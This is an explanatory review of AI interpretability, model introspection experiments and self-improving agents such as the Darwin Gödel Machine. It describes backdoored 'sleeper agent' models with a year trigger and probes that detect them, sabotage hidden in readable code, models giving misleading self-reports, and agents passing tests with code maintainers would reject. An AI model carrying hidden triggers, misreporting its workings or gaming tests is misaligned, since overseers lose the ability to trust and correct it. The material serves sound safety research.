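Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods for finding and storing that complexity. People still design some of the structure in his examples. Modern vision networks use convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, but programmers no longer have to specify what a cat looks like.

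This is why developers learn so little from the winning methods. A programmer has to understand a rule of thumb for chess before writing it down, but a team whose network learns by playing itself needs to understand only the training procedure. Whatever the network discovers about chess stays in its weights. Search by itself can have a similar effect. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, points out that someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

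In 2023, Soares argued that AI used to be a science, because early researchers were trying to develop a theory of how thinking works. They failed, and most people in the field now train larger networks without trying to understand minds. He accepted that there is plenty to learn about how those networks solve problems, but he expected that the fastest way to build more capable systems would still reveal little about how they work. If so, a company racing its competitors has little reason to stop and study its systems.

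He also said researchers could show they had recovered the lost understanding by writing small programs by hand that do things previously possible only through training, and by predicting a system's strange failures before anyone ran into them. He thought this would bring its own danger, since anyone who could see the mess inside a network could also tidy it up and make the AI more capable, probably before they learned to make it safe. One critic answered that safety and capability might depend on different kinds of understanding, since predicting that a network will behave well in new situations may not require knowing it well enough to rebuild it.

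Other critics found it odd to call a field less scientific once it had working machines to study, since aerodynamics didn't stop being a science when people began building aeroplanes. A colleague of Soares replied that engineers can explain why an aeroplane flies, while knowledge of neural networks is more like ancient knowledge of cooking or medicine. The critics are right that a science of trained networks exists, but Soares's main claim requires only that developers can keep improving their models without waiting for that science, as they have so far.

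### Could developers have avoided opacity?

People who think opacity was unavoidable argue that the alternatives performed worse. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, in which programmers encoded knowledge as definitions and rules. By the 1990s, researchers in language and vision had found that statistical methods worked much better. The Cyc project kept encoding knowledge by hand for decades, but it fell behind too.

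One programmer who had worked with veterans of the 1980s boom thinks opaque internals were inevitable. Pictures and sounds reach a computer as long lists of numbers. To interpret them, a system has to weigh many pieces of evidence at once and answer in probabilities, since a speaker probably said one word but might have said another. The programmer concludes that any system that does this will end up as giant tables of numbers that nobody can read.

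This explains why an intelligent system needs a lot of numbers, but not why people can't read them. Graham's filter combines many pieces of evidence into a probability too, and people can read its numbers. The argument also requires that the features that matter in pictures and language are mostly too numerous or too tangled for people to name. The failure of hand-written rules makes that plausible, but it is weaker evidence about what a much faster and more patient programmer could write.

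Others say that opacity was a choice. If unreadable systems are likely to kill everyone and readable ones aren't, people could agree to use the readable ones even though they work worse. That is a reasonable objection to calling opacity unavoidable, but it would mean giving up much of what AI can do. A compromise would be to let a system's knowledge of the world stay opaque as long as people can read its goals. Current training methods don't put the goals in a separate, labelled place, so this would also need a new way of building AI.

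### Having AI write a readable successor

A 2024 proposal called constructability would use today's opaque AI to write plainly coded systems to replace it. The work would go in rounds:

1. Programmers start with a simple program in ordinary code, perhaps written by a language model. Where code can't yet do the job, they use small neural networks, each trained for one narrow task.
2. They run the program, and AI models find and explain its mistakes. In Go, for example, an existing program could flag a losing move and a language model could explain what was wrong with it.
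3. A coding model turns the explanation into a proposed change to the code.
4. Other models and human reviewers read the change, test it and try it in simulations. They accept it only if it works and they can follow it.
5. After many rounds, the developers release the audited program. The powerful coding model stays confined in the laboratory.

The proponents don't want to build a single general agent this way, because they think a fully autonomous advanced AI would be too dangerous even if people could read its code. They would prefer many narrow programs that work together. For example, a household robot could have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog.

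Their best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which played far better than any human before it used a neural network in 2020. Over ten major versions, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the standard rating formula, a gap of 780 points means that the newer version would score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-780/400}} \approx 0.99$$

or about 99% of the points against the older one. So people can improve a written program enormously without making it much longer.

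They also estimated how much code a mind might need. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for twenty years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. They see no conflict with the bitter lesson, since a coding model that tries thousands of programs also uses large-scale search and computation.

Their own prototype, which recognized daisies by combining small networks for petals and for the yellow disk in the middle, was less encouraging. It was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%, while an ordinary network of similar size reached 92%. People also had to sort the pieces of the training images by hand, because the AI models of the time were too unreliable at it.

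Coding models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have had more success with narrow tasks. Poesia (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had a language model write small functions that each measure something about the data, then combined them in a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to an answer. When a branch needed a better question, the method prompted the model for new functions. The resulting programs were often competitive with neural networks at judging chess positions and classifying images and text. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a coding model write one rule at a time, and their method beat other rule-learning methods by large margins on text.

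*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes an even clearer case. GPT-5 received 100 numbers, each 100 digits long and labelled as prime or not. It first tried simple rules about the digits, then remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method of checking for primes. People can read, test and edit the resulting program. But mathematicians already knew the method, and primality has a short, exact definition, unlike most of what a language model does. None of these systems can hold a conversation. The proponents themselves said the crucial uncertainty was whether plain code, or a hybrid, could ever beat the Go program AlphaZero or the early language model GPT-2.

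Some of the evidence for the proposal is also weaker than it looks. The proponents cited Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the formula that scores a robot's movements during training. People can read the formula, but the robot's controller is still a neural network. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) calls the controllers that such methods produce "neural and opaque". In that paper's own method, the language model writes the controller itself as code, which is closer to what constructability requires.

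Another objection is that an untrustworthy AI could hide something harmful in code that looks fine. Programmers compete to do this in the Underhanded C Contest, where a good entry looks like an innocent mistake. To be sure of catching sabotage, reviewers therefore have to catch every bug. Strict coding rules would help. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires nearly every loop to have a limit on how many times it can repeat, which makes a program much easier to check.

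People can also read code without understanding it. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines short, readable programs that language models had evolved for fitting items into as few containers as possible. Earlier researchers had praised such programs as interpretable. One program's behaviour changes at a threshold of 21, a number that appears nowhere in its code. By the study's standard, a user who understands a method can predict its results correctly and efficiently, and these programs failed that test.

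This difficulty would be much greater with 100 million lines. If a careful reviewer can check 200 lines an hour, reading them all once would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. A large company could afford that, but it would end up with hundreds of people who each knew a small part. No human team would ever have had the theory that Naur thought a living program needs. The company could ask the AI that wrote the code to explain it, but then it would be relying on the opaque system it had hoped to replace.

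## How much can people, or AI systems themselves, see of those internals?

Nobody has yet written a readable program that can replace a large language model, so anyone who wants to know how one works has to examine the trained network. Researchers can record every number the network calculates, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

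Most of the surveyed methods start from activations, the numbers a network's units pass on while it processes a text. Activations change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same after training.

### Probes

A probe is a small formula that predicts one fact from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on texts where the fact is true and texts where it is false, record the activations at one layer, and fit the formula to separate the two groups. Then they test it on new texts.

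One of the most striking results concerns "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately train to behave well until they encounter a trigger. For example, a model might behave normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully if it gives 2024. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for such a model without showing the probe the trigger or any harmful behaviour. They wrote a short exchange in which a person asks an assistant whether it is doing something dangerous. They recorded the activations $h$ when the assistant's answer was "yes" and when it was "no", and subtracted the averages:

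$$u = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}$$

To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching entry in $u$ and adds up the results. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe scores the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

This was a favourable test, because researchers had planted the behaviour and it changed the activations so much that many different probes could have detected it. A deceptive tendency that arose by itself might change the activations less.

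A probe can also find only the information researchers chose to look for, and finding it doesn't show that the model uses it. To check whether it does, researchers can remove the part of the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can turn up concepts that nobody chose in advance. Most neurons do several jobs at once, probably because a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread across many of them. To separate these patterns, researchers:

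1. record the activations $h$ at one layer over a very large amount of text;
2. train a second network to convert each $h$ into a much longer list, $z$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the activations from that list;
3. read the texts that make a particular entry large, and give the entry a label such as "Portuguese" or "tax filing".

Each entry in the list is a feature. The second network learns by minimizing

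$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version of $h$. The first term penalizes mistakes in rebuilding the activations, the second penalizes the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Anthropic found its 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way.

Which features an autoencoder finds depends partly on chance, so they aren't a fixed list of the model's concepts. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, starting from different random numbers, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common, clear concepts tend to recur, but rare ones vary a lot. Features can also have gaps. For example, a feature that seems to detect words starting with S may stay inactive for "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Someone using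 the first feature to monitor the model would miss that case without knowing it.

### Circuit tracing

Features show what a model represents, and circuits show how it gets from one step to the next. Researchers understand one circuit especially well. Suppose a small model reads the sequence A B C A B and must predict the next letter. It uses attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. One head marks each position with the letter before it, so the position of C is marked "after B". At the second B, another head finds that mark and makes C more likely as the next letter.

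Studying larger models takes more elaborate methods, such as circuit tracing. Researchers replace the parts of the network between the attention heads with a trained substitute built from sparse features. They run one prompt through the modified network and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Removing the weak links leaves a diagram of the computation, which they can test by changing a feature in the original model.

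The substitute is a rough copy. When researchers used it alone in an 18-layer model, its most likely next word matched the original's on about half of the prompts. They can add corrections to make the two match exactly on a given prompt, but the features don't explain those corrections. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original model, so it can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Training the substitute for a model with 9 billion weights took about 3,800 hours of computation on a powerful AI chip. The number of weights in the substitute grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

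According to the survey, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the one behaviour it describes. Nobody has explained a comparable share of a whole large model. If researchers examined 30% of a model's computation and found no mechanism for deception, one could still exist in the other 70%.

Even careful explanations of small networks can be incomplete. One team explained how networks had learned group operations, which generalize addition. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Such revisions are normal in science, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may not have time to wait for them.

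### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Researchers can't label millions of features by hand, so they have used language models to help since at least 2023. One model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of the feature. Another uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new texts, and researchers compare the predictions with the actual activations.

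AI agents now design the experiments too. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese, among 131,072 features in a layer of a Google model. An agent writes texts, sees which features respond, revises its texts and submits one feature. The test has 20 such tasks and compares the agents' choices with features that human experts selected.

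The score has three equal parts. The first measures how prominently the agent's feature responds to the concept compared with the expert's. If the expert's feature ranks 10th on average and the agent's ranks 30th, the agent gets $100 \times 2 \times 10/(30+10) = 50$ points. The second measures whether the feature responds to the concept but not to similar texts, such as an English article about Portuguese. The third measures whether strengthening the feature inside the model, known as steering, moves the model's answers towards the concept.

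| Measure | Human experts | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were almost as good as the experts at finding a feature that correlates with a concept. They were much worse at finding one that steers what the model does, and they often misread their own measurements. Their scores closely followed their general ability, so newer models will probably do better. But the features the experts found scored only 57.75 on steering, so matching the experts would not give anyone full control of a model. The task is also much narrower than explaining how a model thinks.

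In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already studied, and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent ran about 14 tests per component, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones.

The researchers found several reasons to distrust that agreement. Some of the human explanations were doubtful. For example, earlier work had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", but it attended most strongly to the previous token (a word or part of a word) in only 42% of 150 examples. The agent also did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own.

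The most awkward problem was that Claude already knew the answer for one circuit, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked about it directly, Claude listed the components and their jobs from memory, which it had not mentioned during the analysis. To test whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled numbers. Its accuracy fell sharply once the noise exceeded 70%, so it was not relying on memory alone.

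Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need a human answer for comparison. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. On the Mary and John circuit, the experts' groups of heads scored 0.21 on this check, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28, so the agent had found some real structure, but less than the experts had.

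### Asking the model

An AI that could observe its own workings directly might not need these tools. Language models readily describe their thoughts, but they could be imitating the many human descriptions of thoughts in their training data. A model's report counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it describes.

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by asking it what it would do in an imaginary situation and comparing its prediction with that of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better, it must have information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports evidence of this on simple tasks, but models struggled to predict longer outputs, such as a story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) bases its conclusion on a comparison of what 21 open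 models said about language with the probabilities they gave to actual sentences. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models do have special access to their own tendencies, but that skill at one kind of self-prediction doesn't easily carry over to another.

All of these studies compare what a model says with what it does. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the model's internal state directly and asked whether it could tell. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, set four conditions for introspective awareness:

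- **Accuracy.** The description has to be correct.
- **Grounding.** If the internal state had been different, the description would have changed too. A model may correctly call itself a neural network only because training taught it to.
- **Internality.** The model must not work out its state by reading its own output, as it could if it noticed that it kept writing about the sea.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model has to register something about the state before describing it. Suppose someone stimulates the neurons for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love". It may simply have been pushed towards the word.

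To get a rough pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread".

Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, Lindsey added the bread pattern to its activations at one layer. The prompt was the same with or without the injection. Another AI model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent and report detecting an injected thought before correctly naming the concept.

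Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, across 50 randomly chosen words. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The rate of false reports is therefore low but not necessarily zero, since a model that made them 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 trials.

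The model failed in several ways. If the injection was too weak, it usually detected nothing. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated its response, and it might say that it could see dust. In one case, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

To test whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey tried the same patterns with unrelated questions to which the normal answer was no. The model didn't say yes any more often. In another version of the experiment, the model could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. The success rate was still 18%.

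But the result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. He also couldn't verify the details that models added, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". He had only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model has features, which the researchers call gates, that promote the answer "No" when someone asks about an injected thought. A very large number of other features each respond to disturbances in a particular direction. An injection activates some of these, and together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers restored the gates to their normal level during an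 injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

This mechanism appears to come from training on human preferences, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before that stage, models claimed to detect an injected thought about as often when there was none as when there was one.

Training also seems to hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. The researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests and tested it again at a moderate injection strength:

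| Result | Normal model | Refusal pattern removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detects it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports a thought when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

So standard tests may considerably underestimate what models can detect. But in both columns, the model failed to name the concept in more than half the cases where it detected something. Detection and naming also rely on largely separate mechanisms.

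### What the critics dispute

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (2026), reach a similar conclusion from their own experiments on open models. The models could often detect an injected disturbance but made up what it was about. Some of the detection, though not all, might come from the injection making the ordinary text seem improbable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) take this objection further in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that models can pass some introspection tests by using clues in the text or by detecting that something is abnormal. They want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's own states, as Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*.

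Zou and colleagues designed a harder test, partly in response. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three open models which position it was. The models averaged 44–66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. One group of attention heads affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped choose the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different position, the models most often reported that one. The ability was still fragile. When they shuffled the digits labelling the positions, one model correctly reported "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

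In their view, detecting an abnormal internal state can itself count as introspection, as long as the model's report depends on that state in the right way. This part of the dispute is mostly about what "introspection" means. Everyone involved could agree that the models detect something real and still disagree about how much else they can detect.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that these tests may be easier than they look. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed a model nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations.

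| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early (8.4 billion tokens) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model did no better than guessing, even though a probe could easily extract the answer from its activations. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace because of how information flows through the network. The model later learns to report that trace, but it could do so without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The result also depended on which layer the researchers disturbed. When they chose a slightly later one, the finished model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

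Rubin and colleagues don't claim to rule out introspection, and didn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. But a model that can locate a large artificial disturbance may have very little information about how it normally reaches an answer.

### Does understanding require something more complex?

Some people think that no system, however advanced, can fully understand itself. They argue that to understand a thing, a mind needs a model of it and spare capacity to think about that model. The mind would therefore have to be more complex than the thing it understands, which is impossible when that thing is the mind itself.

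The argument seems to imply that a system can't even contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. But a simple trick avoids the regress. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it produces the same text. The words in quotation marks are the material to copy, and the same words outside them are the instructions for what to do with it. Computer programs can do this too. In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem which implies that a program can obtain its own complete code and then do any computation with it, such as counting its instructions or searching for errors.

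The argument does support a narrower claim, that no smaller part of a machine can hold an exact record of every state the whole machine might be in. A machine with $n$ bits of memory can be in $2^n$ states, while a part of it with $n-1$ bits can be in only half as many. But understanding a design doesn't require such a record. Engineers understand chips with billions of transistors by studying one part at a time, reusing explanations for repeated parts, and keeping notes outside their heads. An AI could do the same, keeping its notes in files.

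Prediction is harder, though sometimes there is a shortcut. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs this takes $2^{64}-1$ moves, or about 585 billion years at one move a second. But a short calculation gives the position after any move, without working through the earlier ones.

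No method can provide such a shortcut for every program. Suppose somebody had a predictor that could always say whether a program would answer yes or no, and do so before the program finished. Then a programmer could write a program, $D$, that works as follows:

1. $D$ obtains its own code, which Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It runs the predictor on that code.
3. It gives the opposite answer.

If the predictor says that $D$ will answer yes, $D$ answers no, and vice versa. So the predictor is either wrong about $D$ or too slow to finish before $D$ answers. The same limit applies to an AI that tries to predict all of its own decisions, so in some cases it has to make a decision to find out what that decision will be.

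This limit doesn't prevent a system from understanding its own design. People who knew how Deep Blue worked still had to run it to find out its next move. An AI could also predict its own behavior correctly in most ordinary situations, or run a copy of itself and watch what it does.

The complexity argument is stronger when applied specifically to trained networks. A trained network might have no explanation much simpler than its billions of weights. An AI could store a complete description of such a network but find little in it to understand. Researchers have found circuits and features that show trained networks do have some simpler structure. Nobody knows how much of the rest can be simplified, and logic alone can't settle the question.

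### How much an AI would need to know to redesign itself

Yudkowsky's seed AI had to understand its own memory algorithm well enough to write a better one. No introspection experiment has found anything close to this. In the best-known experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 identified a single planted concept about 20% of the time. The open models that could locate a disturbance didn't explain how they normally store a memory or make a plan.

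Models can also be wrong about how they do simple tasks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which matches how people write about addition but not what the model had computed.

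Training can improve some self-reports. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to disclose hidden goals with high accuracy. A model's goals are important for safety, but an engineer who knew them still wouldn't know which weights to change. The survey recommends treating self-reports as hypotheses and testing them with other methods, partly because a model with a reason to mislead people could give a false report.

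An AI with access to its own weights could study them as data, using probes, autoencoders and circuit tracing. It would work faster than people and could run many experiments on copies of itself. But it would start with much the same puzzle as human researchers. In tests so far, AI agents have been worse than human experts at finding the features that change a model's behaviour.

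## Can a system improve itself without understanding itself?

An AI that knows little about its own workings can still improve itself if it has a good way to tell better versions from worse ones. It can change something, test the result and keep what works, much as evolution does. Of two designs named after the logician Kurt Gödel, the Gödel machine relies on proof to judge changes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tests and scores each new version.

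### Rewriting by proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in 2003. It would work like this:

1. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary job and a second program that searches for proofs. It can rewrite both.
2. Its designers give it axioms, statements it may take as true. These describe its hardware, its complete starting code, what is known about its surroundings, and how to measure success.
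3. The proof searcher looks for a proof of one kind of statement: that switching to some particular new code now would lead to more expected success than keeping the old code and searching further.
4. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the switch. The new code may include a new proof searcher.

Suppose a new sorting routine would take 100 seconds to install and save one second on each of the 1,000 remaining jobs, for a net saving of 900 seconds. The machine must also prove that switching now is better than searching a little longer, since it might soon find a routine that saves five seconds a job.

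A Gödel machine requires about the most demanding form of self-understanding anyone has proposed. Yudkowsky's seed AI had to know what its parts were for, but a Gödel machine needs a complete and correct description of itself and has to derive what would follow from changing itself.

Nobody has built one that does useful work. Blind search for a proof is hopeless, since there are about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 symbols drawn from a set of 50, and proofs about real software would be far longer. A cleverer search would skip most of these strings but still miss some real improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

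A harder problem is that most useful changes depend on facts nobody can write down as axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI that writes code. The tool might confuse a model whose training didn't prepare it for such a tool, even though the addition seems bound to help. To prove that it would help, the machine would have to derive how billions of weights will behave on tasks it has not yet seen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice without very restrictive assumptions about the system.

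### Rewriting by test

Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the proof. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
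2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it does well, it gets more, up to 200 in one of the experiments.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The team ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages.

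| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with a different model (o3-mini) | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The drop from 38.0% on a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks to 30.7% on the full test shows a danger of selecting agents by test score. An agent that solves 31% of all such tasks will typically score about 6.5 percentage points above or below that on a sample of 50. A search that produces dozens of agents and picks the one with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one whose score was partly luck. The full test is the better measure, and the agent still more than doubled its score on it.

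The improvements were the sort a human programmer might make. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. On SWE-bench, the best of these agents did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organizers, but not as well as the best commercial agents.

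Comparison runs suggest that both the self-improvement and the archive mattered. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents changing themselves. A system that always worked from its latest version, without the archive, also did less well, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench got worse twice, at rounds 4 and 56, before it got better.

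Still, these agents changed only the Python program around the language model. The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. The loop also relied on the assumption that an agent which solves more benchmark tasks is better at improving itself.

That assumption is shaky, because tests measure only part of what makes code good. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates from an organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. A loop guided only by test scores does not select for fixing whatever the maintainers disliked. However, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, so it had learned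 something more general than how to pass one benchmark. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller improvement on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can improve itself without understanding all of itself. It improved by reading its own Python code and learning from records of its failures, without any information about how its language model worked.

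### Changing the improver, and changing the weights

Later systems removed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the search chooses parents. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks but its offspring average 40%, while agent B solves 35% and its offspring average 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to choose A, at least until A had many offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose B because it rates an agent by the combined performance of the agent and its descendants.

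The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which writes new tools for itself while working on a software problem, rather than in a separate round of self-improvement.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, getting better at programming also helps an agent rewrite itself, because rewriting itself is a programming task. Getting better at writing poetry would not help it do this. Hyperagents (2026) goes further by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to make modifications, which has led to improvements in several fields, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

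Other researchers have had models change their own weights. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes facts that follow from it. An ordinary training program then adjusts the model's weights to fit those notes, and the researchers ask questions about the passage without showing it again. When the notes lead to better answers, the model is rewarded for writing similar notes. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and eventually 47.0% after training on its own notes. However, it tended to forget earlier passages as it took in new ones.

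The SEAL model determines what it is trained on, but it does not inspect its weights or set their values; the same procedure that trains other networks adjusts them. So a model can change its own weights without understanding what they mean.

### How AI helps build the next AI

AI companies run a much larger version of this loop, with people in it. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes how people and AI agents divide the work. The agents write and run code, repair the software that research depends on, and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing.

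Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes much the same division. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it remains far behind them in choosing what to work on. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity, since it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

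Even a large discount leaves a substantial gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Suppose, for illustration, that coding makes up 0.4 of a researcher's contribution and everything else stays the same. Output would then rise by a factor of $8^{0.4}$, or about 2.3.

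People disagree about what this will lead to. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, found that some observers see it as a step towards fully automated AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others see another software tool like those programmers already use. Knowing how much faster the models themselves are improving helps in deciding between these views.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

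The best outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most information about such risks has come from AI companies.

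According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

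Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend once the graph includes unreleased internal models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is quite unsure. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. METR also reports that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers told it of "signs of life".

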